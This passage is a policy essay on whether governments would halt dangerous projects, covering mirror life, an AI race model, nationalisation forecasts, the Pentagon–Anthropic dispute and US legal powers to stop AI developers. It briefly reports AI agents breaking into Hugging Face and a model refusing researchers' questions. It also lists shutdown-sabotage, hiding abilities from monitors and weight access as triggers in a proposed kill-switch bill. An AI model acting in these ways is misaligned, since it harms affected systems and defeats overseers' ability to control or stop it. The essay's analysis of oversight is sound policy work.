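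The Congressional Research Service noted that some researchers were not convinced it was prudent to raise the alarm so long before anyone had shown that mirror life was feasible or documented a threat from it. A first step would be to build an ordinary cell from nonliving parts, which nobody can yet do. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) records a British expert meeting, chaired by the government's chief scientific adviser, at which participants were unsure how a mirror bacterium would behave. Its reversed molecules might hide it from the immune system but also make it worse at invading cells. Participants thought some existing antibiotics would work against an infection, which the scientists behind the warning considered unlikely, though nobody could treat an entire ecosystem. Participants also opposed stopping all research into mirror life, because mirror molecules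 are harmless in themselves and promising as drugs. The 38 scientists wanted to prevent only the organisms, so the two groups were closer than the headlines suggested.

Governments and public bodies have since taken several steps, most of them mild. Britain's main research funder added mirror organisms to its list of work that could be misused, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board said international safeguards should exist well before mirror life becomes possible.

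The United States went further. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) ended federal funding for dangerous biological research, defined in a footnote to include creating mirror organisms. The policy states that the worst kinds of research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance". But according to another footnote, stopping such work at every American institution would require new legislation. Universities that take federal money for the life sciences must report similar work they do with private money. The policy only encourages laboratories that take no federal money to provide equivalent oversight, and warns that failing to do so may count against them in later applications.

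This is some evidence against the first claim, although the policy never calls the danger existential. A government said in writing that nobody should do certain work, but left private laboratories legally free to do it. The policy came 19 months after the warning. Both the legal gap and the delay are easier to excuse because no mirror organism was close to completion.

Mirror life is also about the easiest such case a government could face. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts it with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and already existed when experts raised the alarm. Nobody has made mirror bacteria, and by most accounts they offer few benefits. Under the rule, C is therefore close to zero, and a tiny probability is enough to justify a ban. Frontier AI has enormous commercial and military value, and the companies building it have not given it up the way Adamala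 and her colleagues gave up mirror cells.

### Warning shots

Some people who accept that governments are unconvinced about AI expect a warning shot to change that in time to prevent a larger disaster.

There is good evidence that governments respond to disasters more than to arguments. After COVID-19, Britain wrote a new pandemic strategy, promised over £1.8 billion for a network of biosecurity centres and held the largest non-military national exercise in its history, involving thousands of people from first responders to ministers. A recent disaster also protects officials who act, because it is hard to accuse them of inventing the threat. If Wiblin's account is right, the Hugging Face break-in appears to have won over more members of Congress on AI policy than years of essays had.

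The case against relying on warning shots is that governments tend to prepare for the disaster they have just had. Much of Britain's spending went on detecting outbreaks and making vaccines quickly, which would help little against a mirror bacterium. The UK government mentions mirror biology only as something new technology might lead to in the longer term.

COVID-19 was also an ambiguous warning, because scientists and governments still dispute whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory. In the United States the pandemic strengthened calls for tighter control of risky virus research, but the rules kept changing. In January 2025 the Trump administration suspended its predecessor's policy before it took effect, and that May it ordered a replacement, Reason (2025) reported. The replacement arrived in July 2026, more than six years after the pandemic began. Infectious disease experts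 warned that it could leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). They may be wrong, but a government that acts after a disaster can still make the original problem worse.

Al-Shifa suggests how an attack can lead a government to act on a mistake. The embassy bombings were a real warning about al-Qaeda, and they made American leaders readier to act on a soil sample they already had, but they didn't make the sample more reliable. After a warning shot, officials demand less evidence, so they miss fewer threats but raise more false alarms, unless they also learn something new from it about which projects are dangerous.

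Some dangers may give no warning. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that there would be few reliable early signs of trouble, and that the first successful experiment might also be the moment when containment becomes impossible. They conclude that governments must act before the first mirror organism exists, and should start on laws and treaties now because these take a long time. The scientists who gave up work on mirror cells were persuaded without a disaster, but they had the expertise to follow the argument themselves, which few ministers have.

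AI has already caused smaller accidents, so it gives more warning than mirror life would. But officials may not recognise these accidents as warnings. The Hugging Face attack had several features that people worried about loss of control had long described, yet governments treated it mainly as a hacking incident.

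## Choosing to stop a project rather than take it over, tolerate it or compete

A government that understands how powerful a project is may want the project for itself. The Japanese police had no use for Aum Shinrikyo's sarin, but armies and intelligence services pay for the abilities that could make an AI system deadly, such as breaking into computers or designing weapons.

Such a government can stop the work. It can take over the project by seizing it, buying it or directing it so closely that ownership hardly matters. It can tolerate the project, perhaps with some rules, and leave the owners in charge. Or it can compete by speeding up the project, or starting another, so that a rival does not finish first. Only stopping the work would make the first claim true.

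Stopping a project is attractive to a government when the finished product would be useless or deadly to its owner, no rival would continue the work, and few people would lose money. Mirror life nearly meets all these conditions. Takeover makes more sense when the product is valuable and the government distrusts the owners but could keep their staff. Governments tolerate projects that bring benefits now and dangers later, and they also tolerate projects by default while ministers are still arguing. They have more reason to compete when a rival is close, especially if they expect the winner's lead to be permanent. Frontier AI is valuable today, its worst dangers are disputed, and American and Chinese developers are not far apart, so officials will find reasons to tolerate it, take it over or compete long before they find a reason to stop it.

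### A worked example with two governments

Suppose countries A and B each have one company close to building superintelligence, and each government can shut its company down or let it continue. On a scale from 0 to 100, each government gives 0 to everyone's death, 20 to living under a rival that controls superintelligence, 60 to the world as it is, and 100 to controlling superintelligence itself.

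If only one company goes on, it finishes. If both go on, each is equally likely to finish first, and the loser's project then has no effect. The company that finishes first keeps control of its system with probability p, and otherwise everyone dies. A's average score is therefore 100p if only A goes on, 20p if only A stops, and 60p if both go on.

| What the governments do | A's score if p = 0 | If p = 0.5 | If p = 0.8 |
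|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| A goes on, B stops | 0 | 50 | 80 |
| A stops, B goes on | 0 | 10 | 16 |
| Both go on | 0 | 30 | 48 |

When p is 0, both governments are sure that the project kills its owner too. A is then better off closing its company if B also stops. If B goes on, A loses nothing by closing it, because everyone dies whatever A does.

At 0.8 the incentives reverse. If B stops, A scores 80 by going on and 60 by stopping, and if B goes on, A scores 48 by going on and 16 by stopping. The same is true for B, so both go on and score 48, although each would score 60 if both stopped.

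The middle column is the most worrying, because both governments think the project is as likely as not to kill everyone. Each would stop if it were sure the other would too. But if A expects B to go on, A scores 30 by going on and only 10 by stopping.

These scores are invented, and a score of 60 for the present world makes the governments rather reckless, because each would accept a 40% chance of human extinction to win. Suppose they score the present world at 95. At p = 0.8, A no longer wants to go on alone, since 80 is less than 95. But the two bottom rows stay the same, so A still goes on if it expects B to. A cautious government can therefore join the race because it fears the other side will go on.

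If the haste of racing lowered the chance of keeping control from 0.8, A would do better to stop alone only once that chance fell below about 0.27. Overconfidence strengthens A's incentive to race. If A thinks its own company has a 0.8 chance of keeping control and B's company only 0.3, it scores 43 by racing and 6 by stopping, and it can justify racing to itself as a way to protect the world from B's carelessness.

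A government therefore has the strongest incentive to stop when it is certain of disaster, and even a modest belief that someone might control the result weakens that incentive. The example leaves out inspections, threats and sabotage, which could all change what A expects B to do. It also assumes that A would hate to live under B. If A did not mind who won, it would gain nothing by racing.

### Forecasts of a takeover

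Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, finds it "an insane proposition" that the US government would let a start-up develop superintelligence. In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He imagines something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, not necessarily literal nationalisation. In his scenario, the leading developers would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

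Aschenbrenner relies on two precedents for governments that act late but on an enormous scale. In early March 2020 New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP. The American atomic bomb project began with $6,000 for the physicist Enrico Fermi, and officials launched a full-scale effort only after ignoring, for months, a British report that a bomb was inevitable. Both cases show how fast a state can change course, but the government shut things down only in the first. In the second it built the weapon, and the project Aschenbrenner describes follows that model. He thinks officials might delay a training run for three months if the warning signs were bad enough, but he also wants the project to beat China.

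His deadline has not passed, and parts of his forecast look accurate. He expected a terrifying demonstration, perhaps of AI hacking critical systems by itself, and a sombre mood in Washington by 2026 or 2027. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, and the director of national intelligence now leads a task force on superintelligence. But the leading developers remain separate companies, and Anthropic has sold shares to the public, which is hard to reconcile with a secret national project.

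A rival forecast from the same year, called soft nationalisation, is that the government will gradually gain control by using one power after another, such as inspections, officials stationed inside companies, limits on customers, licences for large training runs and seats on boards. Full ownership would be a last resort, because the companies are enormous, their AI work is tied up with the rest of their business, and American officials believe in private competition. Under this forecast, the United States will also not slow frontier AI without an agreement that includes China.

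Soft nationalisation fits the events of 2026 better than a single grand project does. The government intervened several times with limited measures and did not take over any company. But the forecast is easy to satisfy, because almost anything a government does to a company counts as one of the powers the forecast covers. It also predicts that government control will grow, but the Commerce Department soon lifted its June export controls.

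Nick Bostrom predicted nationalisation in 2014 but argued against it in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025). He proposed leaving development with one or more companies whose shares people and governments worldwide could buy. The host government would promise not to expropriate the companies, but it could still block unsafe products and even shut down work on more advanced models until they met certain standards.

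Bostrom thinks well-established property rights are more reliable than a new institution created for the purpose, and that rival states would have less reason to race if they owned part of the winner. He also argues that a company with shareholders around the world would be more representative than an American state project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership.

His plan would protect companies by making a takeover harder, and some of that protection would also hinder a shutdown. He wants influential people to own shares so that they have a personal reason to defend the company's property rights, but they would also lose money if the government closed the company. He suggests spreading data centres across several countries so that no single state can seize them. An American order to stop would still bind the company, but American officials could not enter a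 building in another country to enforce it.

Bostrom is making a proposal, so events cannot prove him wrong as they could Aschenbrenner. Anthropic's flotation brought part of the proposal closer, but the US government has not offered the company the assurances Bostrom wants. In February 2026 the defence secretary threatened to force Anthropic to supply its technology on his terms.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

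American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. The company passed an 18-month security review, built special versions for national security work, and in July 2025 won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These facts come from the undisputed part of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court also found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two prohibitions, which were only contractual, and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

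In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, one on autonomous lethal weapons and one on surveillance. Dario Amodei said that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do for surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit any lawful use.

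The Pentagon denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the local radio station WFMD. If that is true, the two sides mainly disagreed about who decides how the government uses the technology.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a "supply-chain risk", which would cut it off from the Pentagon and everyone who worked with the Pentagon. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence,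 to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The Pentagon made the label formal on 3 March under two separate laws. It never carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act.

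### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each law, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum, most of which relied on the claim that Anthropic could access its models after delivery. The government no longer defended that claim, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also noted that Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he called it a threat.

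In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's label while it considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against interference with military supplies during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the label by two votes to one.

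The law Lin considered defines the risk as sabotage by an "adversary", while the other law covers manipulation by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic probably had noble intentions, but said the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the second law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

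Part of the majority's evidence looks weak compared with Lin's ruling. Steptoe says the court relied partly on an incident at an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions. Lin described what appears to be the same incident, saying that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

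For now, the label upheld in Washington remains in force, and a permanent injunction blocks the one that Lin struck down (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment whenever they refuse a Pentagon demand (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to grant one because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

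### What the government wanted from Anthropic

The government was willing to do serious damage to a leading AI developer. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the label cost it billions of dollars in business. The dispute counts against the view that American officials are too timid, or too friendly with the industry, to confront a company of this size. But Hegseth was trying to get more use out of the technology. He threatened to compel Anthropic to keep supplying its product, and he did not ask the company to build anything less powerful.

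Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, was worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and ruining a military operation. People who fear losing control of AI worry much more about the opposite problem, a model that will not shut down.

Anthropic's warnings have become part of the argument for state control. A think tank aligned with Trump cited the company's statements about the threat from frontier AI when it urged the court not to rehear the case, according to Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026). An official who accepts that a technology is very dangerous may conclude that a private company should not set the terms on which the army uses it, which is a stronger reason to take over the project than to ban it.

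The administration may have been able to accept the restrictions themselves. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). OpenAI is describing its own contracts, and the two companies' clauses may differ in ways that matter. But the similarity supports Lin's view that the government was punishing Anthropic for arguing in public.

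Other officials still wanted Anthropic's technology. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers within weeks. But on 1 December, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 became available on a government cloud service to approved cybersecurity teams in the American public sector. Some of the organisations in an earlier trial had reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws in four months. A government will be reluctant to give up a product this useful, whatever it thinks of the company.

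### The argument against slowing down

Trump has opposed slowing AI throughout his second term, mainly for the sake of competition and growth. In January 2025 he signed an executive order that made it American policy to sustain the country's dominance in AI, citing economic competitiveness and national security. In a speech that July he said the United States would win the AI race. His vice president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit in February 2025 that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The White House Accord of September 2026 took the same approach, relying on voluntary commitments.

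People who fear a loss of control, such as Katzke and Futerman, reply that the winner of the race would die along with the loser. In terms of the worked example, the two sides disagree about the value of p. Trump's position makes sense if the country that finishes first will probably control what it has built. His critics doubt that it will, and neither side can measure the probability.

The critics have the better case for a joint pause, which scores higher than a race in every column of the table. But the administration has the stronger case against the United States stopping alone, because closing the American companies scores worse than keeping them open if China would continue anyway and there is any real chance of controlling the result.

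The effect of a delay on competition with China depends on the size of the American lead. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He put the American lead over China at six to twelve months, according to Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки*. Six weeks would use up between about 12% and 23% of that. The leading American companies are only a few months apart, so the same delay weakens Anthropic's position much more against its domestic rivals. The US government could remove that domestic disadvantage by imposing the same pause on all of them. Amodei wants governments to restrict the training or release of models whose abilities exceed their safeguards. He also proposes a 14-day wait before a company uses a new frontier model to build its successor.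 Such rules would bind Anthropic, which he runs, but would also protect it from rivals that chose not to wait.

China's government says it wants both to lead in AI and to keep it under control. Its 2017 plan for AI set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In a governance initiative in October 2023, it said AI should always remain under human control and objected to countries using their technological advantages to hold others back. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. Beijing has talked about keeping control of AI more readily than Washington has, but it did not commit to stopping in any of these statements, or specify what would make it stop.

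Friendly words are also weak evidence in a contest of this kind, since each side gains if the other believes them and slows down. Caroline Zier, a former Pentagon official who now leads national security strategy at OpenAI, said in November that American negotiators should "be very aware" of what information they can expect in return for what they share, Broadband Breakfast reported. That is sensible advice for any negotiator, but OpenAI would also have to obey any agreement to slow down. Only inspections that both sides trusted would let one side learn in time that the other had really stopped.

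### Money and industry influence

AI companies can influence a decision about closing them. Investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. People also move between government and industry. Zier, for example, was deputy chief of staff to the defence secretary before she joined OpenAI. Her move could help the company resist a shutdown, but it could also help officials understand what it is building.

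Industry influence does not always protect AI companies from intervention. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's newest models came after Amazon's chief executive called the Treasury secretary. OpenAI told California's governor in October that it supported requiring "effective shutdown controls" and yearly independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast. That position commits OpenAI to being able to stop, but not to stopping when the state tells it to. The Pentagon went ahead with its campaign against Anthropic even though several technology trade associations and employees of OpenAI and Google sided with the company in court.

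Anthropic was easier to attack than the whole industry would be. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers, so he could punish it without giving up the technology. If the government closed every frontier developer, it would have no other frontier supplier. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic pointed out in its court filings that the Pentagon required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, even after labelling it a risk.

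The economy has also come to depend on building AI. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. That figure overstates the cost of a shutdown, because money, workers and electricity would move to other uses. Furman thought that without the boom, cheaper borrowing and electricity would have made up part of the difference. But the adjustment would take time, and a president who closed the industry would have to face voters in the meantime.

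Anthropic's flotation adds ordinary shareholders to those who would lose from a shutdown. So far they have not objected to a short delay. The company's shares were up 8% when news of the six-week delay to one model came out, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. The price may have risen for other reasons, and investors who accept a six-week delay would probably react very differently to an order closing the company. The longer a government waits, the more savings, jobs and military systems will depend on the project, and the more certain of disaster the government will have to be before it chooses to stop the project.

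## Legal authority to stop a private project

A president who wanted to close a frontier AI developer would need a law that allowed it. As of December 2026, no American statute plainly lets an official order an AI company to stop training a model. The government's lawyers could cite several laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, but most of these apply to an AI project only when it deals with foreigners, releases something or applies for a patent.

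Developers often use a trained model internally for some time before releasing it, so a law that covers only releases can apply too late.

### What existing American law allows

Of these laws, the government has used only export controls to take a frontier model away from its users. In June 2026 the controls applied to users inside the United States because giving a foreigner there access to a controlled product counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, according to the law firm Steptoe. A company that cannot check its users' nationality must therefore withdraw the product from everyone, as Anthropic did.

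Such an export order also covers a developer's own foreign employees, so it could disrupt training and internal use at any company that relies on foreign engineers. But the company could move those engineers to other work and continue. Export law gives officials no obvious ground for stopping American staff from training a model in the United States for their own use. The regulations also generally exempt publicly available software, so they might not apply to a developer that had already published its model weights. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the deemed-export controls on Anthropic's models "just absurd". The government lifted the order before any court had ruled on it.

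In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended export controls to people who use chips remotely, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). American companies had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to China since October 2022. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the department confirmed in May that the requirement also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. But until the new rule, a Chinese developer could still rent the same chips in somebody else's data centre, for example in Malaysia.

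If it works, the rule will give the United States a way to deprive a foreign project of computing power without using military force. It does not apply to an American company using American chips at home. The rule came four years after the first chip controls. The administration that issued it had dropped a broader framework in 2025 and resisted new restrictions until a scandal over the chip maker Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under criminal investigation in the United States. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

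The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is broader. It lets a president who has declared a national emergency block transactions in property in which a foreigner has an interest. Foreigners probably own some of Anthropic's publicly traded shares, so lawyers could find such an interest. But the threat must come in substantial part from abroad, which doesn't describe an American company losing control of its own system. The Act also exempts "informational materials". Two federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's attempt to ban the video app TikTok.

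The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president make companies fill government orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. In February 2026 the defence secretary threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply more. A government could instead try to use it to stop a project by assigning the developer's computers to other work, but no court has said whether the Act allows that. President Biden used another part of the Act in 2023 to demand information from AI developers, which helps a government find out about a project but does not stop it.

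The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if disclosure would harm national security. Such an order restricts disclosure, and officials would have no occasion to issue one to an AI company that never applies for a patent on its training methods.

| Law | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Only if foreigners have access | Only if foreigners have access | To foreigners, and in practice perhaps to everyone |
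| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Only with a foreign threat and a foreign interest | Same | Same, apart from informational materials |
| Defense Production Act | Perhaps, by reallocating computers | Perhaps, by reallocating computers | No clear power to forbid it |
| Invention Secrecy Act | No | No | Only disclosure of inventions in patent applications |

Executive Order 14,409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, adds no legal authority to stop a private project. OODA Loop's *White House Issues Executive Order Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* divides it into three parts: better defences for government computers, a voluntary framework for developers to work with officials before releasing a model, and more enforcement against criminals who misuse AI. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted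 partners get it. The order states that nothing in the framework section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

That disclaimer prevents officials from reading a licensing power into the section, but they can still use powers they have under other laws, as the Commerce Department did ten days later. It does show that the White House did not want a licensing power. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, and a president who sees a technology as an asset has little reason to seek the power to shut it down.

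### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Congress once closed an entire technology to private owners. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the federal government the sole owner of the material that fuels atomic bombs and of the plants that could make it in significant amounts, and put a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of both. The Act also barred patents on atomic weapons and created a category of secret information about them. The government took this category to include ideas that private citizens had worked out alone.

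*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats the Act as a reasonable precedent for classifying dangerous AI research. It notes that there are no widely publicised reports of a non-state group possessing a nuclear weapon. The law may partly explain this, but the difficulty of enriching uranium does too.

The 1946 Act would be much harder to repeat for AI. The government had built the bomb itself, so it already owned almost everything the Act covered. The Constitution would require it to compensate the owners of any AI company it took over, and Anthropic alone could cost more than a trillion dollars. If the government only prohibited the companies' work, it might owe much less. In 1942 officials closed American gold mines to free workers and equipment for the war, and the Supreme Court later held that the owners were entitled to no compensation.

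The Act is also a precedent for nationalisation rather than for a shutdown. It ended private ownership, and the government went on making bombs.

### Truman and the steel mills

In April 1952 the United States was at war in Korea and its steelworkers were about to strike. A government board had recommended a pay rise, but the steel companies refused to pay it unless officials let them raise their prices. President Truman feared that a strike would leave the army short of weapons. On 8 April, a few hours before the strike was due, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies' presidents stayed on to manage the mills for the government. Truman reported the seizure the next day to Congress, which took no action.

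The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge ruled for them on 30 April, but an appeals court suspended his order the same day. The Supreme Court then took the case unusually quickly. On 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, it ruled six to three that the seizure was illegal. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and Truman could point to neither. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize factories during labour disputes. The Defense Production Act then contained a seizure power, which has since lapsed, but the government's lawyers said its procedure was too slow for the crisis.

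Truman returned the mills immediately, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

Lawyers today rely most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. In his view, a president has the most power when Congress has authorised an action and the least when Congress has opposed it. When Congress has been silent, the president's power is uncertain and may depend on events. A president who closed an AI company in 2026 would probably be in that position. If Congress voted down a bill to allow shutdowns, the president's legal position could weaken, because a court might treat the vote as it treated the 1947 vote.

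The comparison is imperfect because Truman wanted to keep the mills working and feared a shortage of steel. A president with convincing evidence that a company was about to kill everyone would have a stronger case in court than Truman did. But Black's argument did not depend on how serious the emergency was, so a worse emergency might not be enough.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In early 1979, *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, prepared to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had little scientific training and no access to classified information. He had worked out the design from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons factories. When the Department of Energy saw a draft, it said the piece contained information that was secret under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite the article. The magazine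 refused, and the government sued in March.

Judge Robert Warren stopped publication the next day and issued a longer-lasting injunction on 26 March. He doubted that the article would enable anyone to build a bomb at home, but he thought it might help a country build one sooner. A mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a mistaken ruling in its favor might lead to nuclear annihilation, after which nobody would have a right to publish anything. His reasoning was close to the rule that a small probability of an enormous loss can justify a burdensome precaution.

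The injunction failed anyway, because other people could do what Morland had done. During the case, a researcher found similar information in a weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials there had declassified the report by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, wrote a long letter to a senator describing how the bomb worked and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed it on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

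*United States v. Progressive* suggests that a government could get a court order quickly. A judge stopped publication within a day because of a danger that he himself considered unlikely. But he could bind only the magazine. A court order against an AI company would likewise not bind anyone outside it who had a copy of the weights or knew how to build an equivalent model.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment's protection of speech would make it harder to suppress AI research than to control the models. They expect courts to protect the algorithms but probably not the weights, and to accept a well-designed system that requires government approval to release models. Classifying research would restrain speech before publication, which courts allow only when the speech poses a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat. The government would have to persuade a judge that AI escaping human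 control met that test.

Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program that the US government treated as a munition requiring an export licence. In 1996 a district court accepted that his software was a form of speech. The dispute never reached the Supreme Court, so the law remains unsettled, but the case shows that a company or researcher could challenge an export control on software as censorship.

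The *Persuasion* reader thought everything depends on finding the right learning algorithm. If that is correct, the most important part of an AI project is also the part the Constitution protects most strongly. But for now frontier training needs a large data centre, and nobody has a free-speech right to operate one without regulation.

The major questions doctrine would also be an obstacle if officials tried to build a licensing system from old laws. Under this doctrine, courts require an agency to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Closing the frontier AI industry would surely qualify. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass new legislation, and they worry that the ordinary process of writing regulations would then be too slow for a technology that changes every few months.

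### Acting first and finding the law later

Seth Herd replies to such objections that governments in a crisis write new laws or do as they please. American history gives this claim some support. In 1861, after President Lincoln let the army detain people without trial, the chief justice ruled that only Congress could suspend the right to challenge a detention. Lincoln ignored the ruling, and Congress approved the policy two years later. Truman held the steel mills for almost eight weeks without lawful authority. In June 2026 the Commerce Department got two frontier models taken offline within hours.

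Herd is probably right that legal doubts would not delay a frightened president for long, but it is less certain that the stop would last. Truman obeyed the Supreme Court during a war, and a president who obeyed a similar ruling would have to let the company reopen. The government could destroy the model weights within eight weeks, and no judge could restore them, but the staff would still know how to train another model. Congress could also legalise the closure in that time if enough members shared the president's alarm.

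His argument is weaker when officials are worried but not convinced, because a missing law gives them a respectable reason to wait. Japanese police waited for evidence of a kidnapping before raiding Aum because making poison gas was legal. American officials wanted nobody to create mirror organisms, but they left some laboratories free to do so because a complete ban needed a new law. The officials dealing with AI in 2026 were also hesitant.

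### The bills in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require developers to be able to slow, restrict or shut down their most powerful systems. The secretary of homeland security could order them to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

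Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the events that would allow such an order. They include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its abilities from monitors or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, as well as unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million of damage. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might begin by telling the company to disable one ability or reduce the system's computing power. The company would also preserve the weights and records, and inspectors could check that it had obeyed.

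The bill would not cover much of a dangerous project. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, that the company offers to others, and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year. It would apparently exempt a new model that had earned nothing, or one that the company used only internally, however dangerous the model was. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the break-in that prompted it.

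The fine for defying an emergency order would be $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year, which is about 0.6% of Anthropic's valuation in November. A company that expected to win the race for superintelligence might decide to pay. But it would probably also face a court order, with its executives risking prison if they ignored it.

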